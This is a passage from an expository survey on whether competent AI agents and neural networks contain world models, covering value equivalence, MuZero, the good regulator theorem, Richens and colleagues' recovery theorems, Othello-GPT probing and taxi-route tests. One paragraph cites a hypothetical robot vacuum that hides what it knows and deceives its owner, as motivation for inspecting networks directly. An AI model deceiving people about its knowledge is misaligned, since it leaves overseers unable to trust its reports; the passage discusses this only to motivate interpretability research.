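Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and their possible results. Repeating the update many times gives the policy's value function. Grimm and colleagues call two models "value equivalent" for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Their principle is that an agent's model only has to be value equivalent to the real world for the policies and functions the agent will use.

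Suppose a robot with faulty steering leaves room A and ends up in B half the time and in D half the time. There is no reward for the move, the discount is 0.5, and a value function assigns 1 to both B and D. The correct update for A is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. A false model in which the robot always reaches B gives the same update, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A second value function assigns 2 to B and 0 to D. With this function, the correct update is still 0.5, but the false model gives 1, so the two models are no longer equivalent.

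Adding policies and functions can only rule out models, and Grimm and colleagues proved that enough of them rule out every model except the true one. In a building with four rooms and two actions, where the agent already knows the rewards, two policies and four functions are enough, provided the policies choose different actions in every room and no function is a weighted sum of the others.

They regard the looser fit as an advantage, because an agent with limited memory shouldn't use it on details that don't affect its plans. They also proved that fitting a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible can fail to find a simpler model that would have been exactly right for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise notes that the usual ways of learning a model ignore what the agent will use it for, so the model may capture irrelevant parts of the environment.

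DeepMind's program MuZero, introduced in 2019, used a model of this kind to play chess, Go and Atari video games extremely well. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes how MuZero learns the model by predicting future rewards, values and actions, then chooses each move by searching through possible sequences of moves in the model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) tested how well the model could evaluate different policies. It did poorly on policies not seen in training, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. The search partly made up for this by favouring moves that MuZero's policy already rated highly, since the model was more accurate for those.

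This finding concerns one design, and later systems may do better. But it fits the value equivalence principle, because a program that learns from its own way of playing gains little from an accurate model of other ways. MuZero was highly competent, planned ahead and had a built-in model, but these did not guarantee a good estimate of where unfamiliar courses of action would lead.

### The good regulator theorem

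In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state in order to control some outcome, as a thermostat responds to a room's temperature. If the title were right, every competent agent would contain a model of its environment.

Their proof relies on a much weaker idea of a model. The regulator sees the state of the system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator sometimes meets the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the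 response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulators therefore gain nothing by varying their responses to a state, and the simplest of them has one fixed response for each state. Conant and Ashby called this matching of responses to states a model.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed response for each state is poor evidence of a model, since the response could be the same for every state. For example, a device that has to keep a room equally dark at all hours can do so perfectly by closing the shutters and leaving them closed, without storing anything about the sun. Predictability is also different from success, because a heater stuck on full power can keep a room at a predictable 40 degrees.

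John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a repair in a 2021 post called "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem". In his version, the regulator receives evidence about the system and stores a record before it learns which of many possible goals it must serve. It then chooses a response using only the goal and the record. To do as well as possible on every possible goal, it needs different records for any two bodies of evidence that would require different responses under some goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the record has to preserve the probability of each state of the system given the evidence.

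Suppose a guard walks around the ring of four rooms at night and leaves a note for a delivery robot that will start in the morning. At most one door is shut, so there are five possibilities. If the robot only ever goes from A to C, the guard only needs to write whether to go through B or D. If the robot may have to take the shortest route between any two rooms, the guard needs to write which of the five possibilities holds, because each door affects the route of at least one delivery.

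Under Wentworth's result, ideal regulators must keep information about the state of a system. A world model, in the sense used here, also requires an estimate of what actions do, so knowing which doors are open is not enough. Richens and colleagues proved a result about such estimates that applies even to agents that make mistakes.

### Goals, failure rates and bets

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of moving between states under each action never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

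The simplest goals are for a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult and the engineer is nearby, a good robot will look for the engineer.

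The failure rate, *d*, compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *d*) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and *d* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The agent can therefore meet this standard even if it usually fails at goals that are nearly impossible for any policy.

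Richens and colleagues proved that someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can compute a world model from those choices. The method is rather like offering the agent bets. Suppose the door between B and C sticks, and a robot that drives at it from B gets through with an unknown probability P. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If it turns left first, it must then get through the door at most *k* times in ten tries, and if it turns right first, it must get through more than *k* times. The robot goes back to B after each try and can take as long as it likes. It makes the same ten tries either way, so skilful driving can't improve its chances, and its first turn shows which result the policy treats as more likely.

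If P is 0.7, the chance of getting through at most six times is about 35%, and the chance of getting through at most seven times is about 62%. A perfect robot will therefore bet on "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or lower and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or higher. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 7 and estimates that P is about 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may also choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate is then less precise but still useful. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete world model.

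### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a certain result, the error in its estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

Each try adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. Some values of the bound are:

| True probability P | Depth *n* | Failure rate *d* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
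| 0.5 | 201 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

Long goals can make up for frequent failure. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate reveals as much at depth 201 as a perfect agent does at depth 51. At depth 2 the bound is useless even for a perfect agent, since guessing 0.5 for every probability is never off by more than 0.5.

The error in the last row is about six times P. If a door jams once in a thousand tries, the recovered model could put the probability at zero. A jam hardly ever happens in the 25 tries that make up a goal of depth 51, so an agent can bet well without having learned that it is possible. A perfect agent would need to handle goals of depth 2,000 or so for the bound to fall to P itself. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited depth may know only the more common results of its actions. This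 gap is serious when a rare result is harmful, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

The bound comes from a general inequality and is often larger than the actual error. When the failure rate is low and the goals are long, the error shrinks roughly as *d*/√*n* + 1/*n*. The proof also requires the agent to be good only at a small set of bets like the one about the door, not at every goal up to depth *n*. Richens and colleagues conclude that, for some sets of simple tasks, any agent that has learned the whole set has enough information, in principle, to succeed at any other task in that environment.

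### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound can't be used at depth 1, where *n* − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues showed in a second theorem that this problem isn't specific to the method. Even a perfect agent may provide no information about any single probability if it only has to bring about a certain state with its next action.

Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce each result, but not the probability that it will. If the agent always pushes a door instead of waiting for it to open, pushing might work 90% of the time and waiting 80%, or pushing might work 2% of the time and waiting 1%. Its choice does imply that pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting, so it has learned something about its environment. But a ranking of actions is not a world model, because it can't be used to work out the chance that a series of actions will succeed.

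Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

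These agents already had a world model, which they had learned from the random steps and used for planning. The method had access only to their choices, so the trial shows that choices can reveal an existing model, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one. With longer goals, the error for the most experienced agents levelled off at 0.031. Most of this was probably error in the agents' own models, because in 10,000 random steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically wrong by about 0.03.

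### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

The original theorem covers agents that never randomise and always see the current state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both conditions.

An agent that randomises could answer every bet by tossing a coin. Exactly one of the two options comes true, so the agent would succeed half the time whatever P was, which is always at least half as good as the best policy. Its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. With *m* tries at the door, the error is then at most

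√(2P(1 − P)L/*m*) + 2L/(3*m*) + 1/*m*

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*). For P = 0.5, 25 tries and a failure rate of zero, this gives about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As the failure rate approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Simpler bets are also enough. The original bets combine a huge number of sequences because seven of ten tries can succeed in many different orders. Cifuentes showed that an experimenter can instead offer a choice between just two sequences, such as getting through the door once or failing several times in a row. Suppose a perfect, deterministic robot chooses seven failures in a row over one success, but one success over eight failures in a row. Then P is at most (1 − P)⁷ and at least (1 − P)⁸, so it lies between about 0.19 and 0.20.

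Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds when an agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. An agent that can never tell which room it is in would still have to know how often the door sticks. This is possible because the bets set no time limit, so after its first turn the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the door often enough. It may not be able to tell when it has achieved the goal.

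Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes and everything looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the door, and nobody can recover P from it. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. These restrictions matter a good deal because most real tasks have some time limit and many artificial agents are rewarded for what their sensors register. The theorem shows what agents need to know to succeed at goals stated in terms of true states, but an agent with poor sensors may never have been able to learn this.

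### Adapting to a changed environment

All these results concern new goals in an environment that stays the same. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a similar theorem about changes in the environment itself. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Suppose a lamp above a door is green whenever the door is unlocked and red whenever it is locked. A robot can press a button that unlocks the door and turns the lamp green in the same step. Its world model gives the probability that pressing the button leads to an unlocked door and a green lamp, which is all it needs to plan deliveries. But these probabilities don't show whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp, through a light sensor, controls the lock. If an electrician rewires the lamp to stay green permanently,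 the door may still be locked in the first case but will always be unlocked in the second. To act correctly as soon as the lamp is rewired, the robot needs to know which is true.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one. An agent could pass every test in one building and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone rewired it. But even an ordinary world model contains some causal information, because it includes the effects of the agent's own actions. The person in Goddu and colleagues' example who only watches traffic lights change colour lacks such information.

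### From a recoverable model to knowledge

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in a broadly competent agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also write that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows, so they don't conclude that every broadly competent agent knows how its world works.

They use "exists in the policy" to mean that an outsider can compute the model from the agent's choices. Similarly, a reader can work out from a complete railway timetable which stations are connected by track, although no page shows the network. Anyone who tried enough deliveries with the third delivery robot, which runs on a table of 1,024 situations, could also work out the layout of the building. A larger table with the correct answer to every bet would satisfy the theorem just as well as a robot that plans its routes.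 If knowledge requires something that the agent can revise in one place when a door changes, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has knowledge.

Whether the agent can use the information in many tasks depends on which form of competence we assume. The proof requires only that the agent do well on the bets, and wandering at random is good enough for those. We could therefore build an agent that stores the correct first turn for every bet and otherwise moves at random. An experimenter could recover an accurate world model from this agent, but it would do no better than chance if asked to go straight from A to B. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's sense, the information would be in the agent but hardly available to it.

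An agent that does well at every goal up to a large depth is different, because some of those goals require it to reach a certain state at the very next step. It can use what it has learned for an enormous range of purposes, which is most of what the usability account requires, but we assumed this ability at the start. The theorem also shows that the agent's success can't rest on a badly mistaken picture of the common effects of its actions. This is a substantial conclusion, although the agent's information might still be right only by luck.

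A different version of the theorem comes closer to what an agent believes. If the agent chooses well by the standard of its own model of the world, we can use the same bets to recover that model, including any mistakes in it. This resembles an older result by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules acts as though they had definite degrees of belief and definite aims. Richens and colleagues observe that results of this kind may assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own version avoids this only by assuming that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it, so we can use it to learn what is in the model but not whether the agent has one.

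The method can also miss knowledge. An agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its choices reveal very little, much as Tolman's unrewarded rats showed little sign of having learned the maze.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He argued that "the world is its own best model", and that a robot should keep looking at its surroundings instead of consulting a description of them. He built robots from layers of simple routines that connected sensors to motors, such as one layer for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering. Together the layers produced sensible behaviour without a map or central plan.

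Rafiee and Sutton (2026) defend a related view in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Enactive accounts of the mind treat perception as something an agent does, such as moving its head to see an object better. On these accounts, the standard for good perception is how skilfully the agent deals with its environment, not how faithfully it represents that environment. Rafiee and Sutton argue that no internal model can fully capture the world, which is far larger than any agent and, from the agent's point of view, always changing. An agent must therefore keep interacting with the world and adjusting to what it finds.

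Sutton also argued that to know is to predict experience, and the two positions are compatible. Rafiee and Sutton list general value functions and learned world models among the formal tools that capture part of the link between action and perception. They object to treating a model as a substitute for the world. In their view, when a pattern breaks, an enactive agent can intervene and explore, but a system that has only learned to continue the pattern has no other way to respond.

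The theorem that Richens and colleagues present as an answer to Brooks answers only part of what he said. He denied that robots need explicit descriptions of the world to reason with, and the theorem doesn't show that they do, since the recovered model may exist only as a pattern in the agent's choices. It does count against the hope that engineers could avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works by training agents without a model. An agent that succeeds at long and varied goals of the kind the theorem describes has already learned this in some form during training.

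The enactive view is a stronger objection to the theorem's assumptions. A robot in an ordinary house faces more situations than anyone could list, the rules change when somebody moves the furniture, and a broken vase can't be restored. In the bets, the agent must also commit with its first action, before it has tried the door. In everyday tasks, an agent can often test things first. A robot that doesn't know how often the door sticks could try it 20 times before deciding whether to take the long way round, and it might do nearly as well as one that knew from the start.

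Richens and colleagues recognise that agents will need to learn while acting in environments too complex to model in advance. They also suggest that animals may have needed world models because some tasks allow only one attempt, such as those in which a first mistake is fatal. How much an agent must know before it starts a task therefore depends largely on whether it can safely learn by trial and error.

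## Representing the world inside a network

The theorems about competent agents show how to infer what an agent knows by giving it goals and watching its choices. This method fails if the agent hides what it knows. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology. Its owner would want to know this even if the robot never acted on it, and couldn't rely on the robot's answers if it might be deceiving people. Flint therefore looked for a definition of knowledge that would let someone examine part of a physical system and tell whether knowledge is building up there. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

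### Why containing information is not enough

The simplest idea, that knowledge resembles what it is about, does not hold for the physical state of a computer's memory. A sailor's chart looks more and more like the coast as he draws it, but when a computer stores the same chart as a file, nothing in its memory looks like a coastline.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it ignores appearances. It measures how much we learn about one thing by finding out the state of another:

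I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, it takes two questions to find it. If a robot's memory always matches the parcel's room, identifying the memory's state also takes two questions. Identifying the pair takes two as well, because knowing one determines the other. The mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits, however the robot encodes the rooms.

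By this measure, a rock in orbit around the Earth has a huge amount of knowledge, because light from the Earth keeps striking it and leaves tiny traces that depend on what people are doing. One reader of Flint's post accepted that the rock has knowledge. Flint replied that he was interested in information that is also ready for action, and nobody could act on the traces in the rock. Counting only information in a computer's digital states would exclude the rock, but then a video camera that records everything would have more knowledge than a person who forgets the details and learns how things work.

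Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, defines knowledge by its effect on what an agent does. A computer has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power for one transmission. At first it doesn't know where the satellite is, and its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it picks up signals, it settles on one position, and its success then depends on the satellite being there. Flint suggests that knowledge makes an agent's success depend on the world being a certain way.

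He turns this into a test by moving an agent without warning into a different environment and comparing its performance with how it would have done had it started there. A go-kart that plans its turns from a camera image will do badly if someone swaps a right turn for a left one at the last moment. A go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall will do no worse than usual, even if it carries a hard drive that records every sensor reading. The test therefore matches most people's judgement that the second go-kart doesn't know the track.

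Flint's test works less well for the two delivery robots. In a mirror image of their building, the robot with a fixed sequence of movements turns right into a wall, whereas a robot trained there would have learned to turn left. The robot with the list of doors reads the signs and delivers its parcels as usual. This comparison suggests that the first robot knows its old building better. Flint would compare many environments, and the second robot would do worse in some of them, such as a building where the doors connect different rooms. But a fixed routine depends on its surroundings at least as much as a map does, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two.

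Flint rejected the definition for another reason. Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action depends on the chart, yet it seems wrong to say that no knowledge was building up on board. A reader objected that the same reasoning applies to the go-kart's hard drive, since anyone could take it out and find accurate recordings of the track. The reader suggested that the two differ in how much computation it takes to get a useful answer from them. A navigator can read the position of a headland directly from a chart, but someone with the recordings would first have to work out the shape of the track.

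### A definition for neural networks

A definition published four years later relies on a similar idea. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg ask in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* whether a simple function can read a simplified picture of the world off a network's internal activity. One of their examples is also a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, and the robot observes it through a camera. The camera image enters a neural network, which produces a pattern of activity and then commands for the motors. The simplified picture is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its activity gives that position. In symbols,

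g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state of the world *w*. Here α turns the world into an observation, f is the part of the network that turns the observation into internal activity, g is the simple function, and φ gives the correct simplified picture. In practice, the two sides only have to match approximately.

The function g must be simple. If the network only stored the camera image, a complicated enough g could still work out where the robot is, even though the network had not. Researchers usually require g to be linear, which means it can only multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. The function φ must also be simple, or at least something a person can understand, because otherwise any pattern in the activity would count as representing something.

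Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases, and a network from 2017 illustrates these conditions. Alec Radford and colleagues trained it to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity showed whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time. Here the simplified picture is the reviewer's opinion, and g just reads the value of that neuron.

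A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the same model directly from the input. The sentiment neuron meets this condition, because no single character of a review shows the writer's opinion. The case would be less clear if g could be any linear function and the input were a count of the words in the review, because counting words like "awful" already gives a fair idea of that opinion. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg stress that raw data often contain more information than people expect. Tables of which words occur near which others, for example, already contain a rough linear model of how countries relate to their capitals. Researchers have found linear representations of geography in language models, but showing that the models learned them in this sense would take more work.

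A model is "emergent" if no simple function could recover it from the network's output. This excludes networks trained to report the thing being modeled. For example, if a network is trained to label reviews as positive or negative, we would expect its activity to reflect those labels. Radford's network was trained only to predict characters, so its sentiment neuron also meets this condition.

Finally, a model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. A network can contain information that its output doesn't depend on. When Radford and colleagues fixed their neuron at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive ones. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count it as a causal but incomplete model. They also mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but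 consider its results unclear.

This definition covers the state of the world but not how actions change it. The delivery robot with the table of movements must keep track of its room, its heading and the doors it has found shut. If it works these out from camera images, its record of them is a representation of the state, even though the robot has no separate information about the effects of its movements. In a related example from Flint, someone who carves the Moon's position into a piece of wood every night has a simple and accurate record, but it is much less useful for action than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. In the rest of this section, "world model" means a representation of states alone.

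### The Othello experiments

The best-known search for such a model used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so a disc may change colour several times. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires tracking which discs each move turned over.

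Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play with a legal move. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so it could predict legal moves in games unlike any it had seen.

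The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks themselves, misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, it misclassified 26%.

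To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe reported, for instance, a black disc in place of a white one, then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because the network partly restored the original disc. If the network relied on the information, its predictions should now fit the edited board. The researchers counted an error for each illegal move among its top predictions and each legal move missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were judged against the edited board. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. These results are hard to explain if the network only remembers which moves tend to follow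 which.

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and it can use the same rule for each if it keeps track of which discs are "mine" and which are "yours". To convert these labels to black and white, a probe must also take into account whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white, and a linear function can't express this either-or condition.

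The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. But they found that the board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may use shortcuts that require only part of the board. Edits to the board still changed its predictions in these positions. The network seems to use both the complete board and shortcuts, which makes the board another causal but incomplete model.

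Later work has mostly confirmed these results and extended them to other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step account shared by many studies, in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. It also cites evidence that even single-layer networks represent the board linearly, although deeper ones do so more strongly. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research on chess in which linear probes could identify the pieces on each square, and editing this information shifted the predicted moves as expected.

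Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between about 3% and 6%. For models trained on a much smaller collection of games by expert players, the two-move error rate was over 20%. A model that had fully learned the rules should find a second legal move about as easily as the first, so the models trained on expert games had probably learned the rules only in part.

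### Is the probe doing the work?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to an unseen player who calls out legal moves and is found to have laid out the game with two kinds of seeds. Anyone could recognise the board in the seeds, but a network's activity is a long list of numbers that researchers need a probe to translate. They train the probe on thousands of examples labelled with the correct answers, so it might learn to compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the nonlinear probes in the original Othello-GPT study.

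Because the network's activity contains information about the moves, and the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could replay the game and report every disc correctly even if the network had never represented the board. But when the same kind of probe was applied to a copy of the network with random weights, whose activity also preserves some information about the moves, it got about a quarter of the squares wrong. The probe evidently needed something that training had added to the network. Linear probes provide stronger evidence, because they compute only weighted sums, which can't replay a game of Othello.

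A probe can also score well without any information about discs being turned over, because a board on which every disc keeps its original colour matches the real board on many squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the score from this simplified board as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers. For example, if the floor were 0.88, a probe with a score of 0.99 would cover (0.99 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 92% of the distance. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes on the original network scored 0.99 and covered 92%. The network's activity therefore reflects the captures as well as the placements.

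Neither check shows that Othello-GPT uses the board. The edits are better evidence of that, because the predicted moves come from the network, not the probe. If the probe had been calculating the board by itself, changing the network's activity so that the probe read a different board would probably not have made the network predict just the moves that are legal on that board.

Yuan and Søgaard tried to get stronger evidence without using probes. They tried to map one model's activity onto another's, and in some cases the two matched with up to 99% accuracy, even when the program wasn't given which positions corresponded. They conclude that the models learned similar features of the board. This supports the view that the representation doesn't depend on one network or one probe. But all the models learned from the same games, so they might share features that have little to do with the board.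 A match also doesn't show that either model uses the shared features, and the edits remain more convincing evidence of use.

Separate probes for 64 squares also reveal little about how a network organises its information. A network might represent "mine" in the same way for every square, or it might have 64 unrelated signals that happen to be readable. Only the first comes close to meeting Evans's generality constraint. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes that model squares and colours as distinct concepts, which a collection of separate probes does not do. It reports that the directions for different squares share structure.

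The Othello probes also show that negative results can mislead. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely represented the board, when in fact it represented the board almost perfectly in different terms. A probe can detect only what its designer thinks to look for. The owner of Flint's vacuum cleaner would have to guess how it might represent human psychology, and a failed search would be weak evidence that it had no such representation.

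Othello-GPT therefore has information about the board and uses it to predict legal moves. It is unclear whether it knows the board in the stricter sense, which requires information to serve many purposes. The edits tested only the task the network was trained for, and testing whether this information helps with anything else would require something like fine-tuning on new tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use leaves the same gap.

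### The same picture from different internals

Othello-GPT and a perfect program with the rules written in would produce almost the same legal moves in very different ways. A stricter comparison needs two networks that behave identically on every possible input. Kumar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every possible input. If two networks draw the same picture, no test of their behaviour can tell them apart.

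Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues took Picbreeder's networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and trained other networks to draw the same pictures. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The new networks reproduced the pictures perfectly but worked differently inside. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explains that researchers can see this by displaying each neuron's activity as a picture, since it varies from pixel to pixel. In the Picbreeder butterfly, the neurons' pictures follow the symmetry of the wings. In the trained copy, they are irregular patches without that symmetry, though they combine to form a symmetrical butterfly.

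The researchers also changed one weight at a time and observed the effect on the picture. Changes to the Picbreeder butterfly usually kept it symmetrical, while changes to the copy frequently broke the symmetry. The Picbreeder network for the apple had separate parts for the background, the body and the stem, but in the copy a single part could affect the body, the stem and the colour. Kumar and colleagues call the organisation of the Picbreeder networks a "unified factored representation". They call that of the copies "fractured", because it scatters one feature over many unrelated pieces, and "entangled", because it mixes different features.

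The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about how networks learn in general. The copies only had to reproduce one finished picture, and that task doesn't reward treating the two wings as a pair. The Picbreeder networks had first drawn a long series of other pictures, from which people kept the ones they found promising. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the path to a picture affects the final representation. If so, the difference may come from the variety of earlier pictures rather than from gradient descent, and a network trained on many tasks might be less fractured. Othello-GPT learned by gradient descent from 20 million games, and its representation of the board is orderly enough for linear probes to read and edit, though the shortcuts it uses late in the game look more like a patchwork.

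Whether a change is meaningful also depends partly on the viewer's judgment. These networks are tiny and only draw pictures. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) acknowledges that Picbreeder may seem an arbitrary choice but defends it as a small world in which researchers can inspect everything.

Even so, three pairs of networks are enough to prove that a network can perform perfectly with either kind of organisation. The practical difference appears when the task changes. Someone could lengthen the Picbreeder apple's stem by adjusting the part of the network that draws it. In the copy, the same adjustment would probably also change the apple's body or colour, and repairing them would take more training. The delivery robots with the list and the table differ in a similar way when a door closes permanently.

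The 2026 paper on forgetting extends this from single adjustments to further training. Networks often lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the paper argues that unified representations resist it. If that holds for larger systems, two agents with equal scores could differ a great deal in how many examples they need to learn the next task and in how much of the last one they forget. An agent with fractured representations might still catch up with enough training, so only a test that measured both the examples needed and the forgetting would detect its disadvantage.

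## Testing for a world model by behaviour on new tasks

Researchers can test a network for a world model without looking inside it by giving it a new task and seeing how it extrapolates. Suppose a network has learned to predict the paths of planets. If it has also learned how gravity works, it should need only a few examples of forces to predict the others. Its score on the original task can't show whether it has learned this, because networks can fit the same training data with different rules and then behave very differently on a new task.

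### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They used a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets to work out routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

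All three did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activity in over 90% of cases. The first network found the shortest route on 97% of journeys that were not in its training data.

A variant of Connect Four shows why legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping a record of the board. Two different boards may allow the same choices for hundreds of moves before a column fills up in one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences of moves.

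Suppose two taxis take different routes to the same corner and have the same destination. Any continuation legal for one is legal for the other, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both routes. If the taxis are at different corners, the network should accept some continuations after one route but not after the other. The researchers counted a network as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn in the continuation a probability above 1%.

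| Training routes | Same corner treated alike | Real differences between corners found | Claimed differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% |

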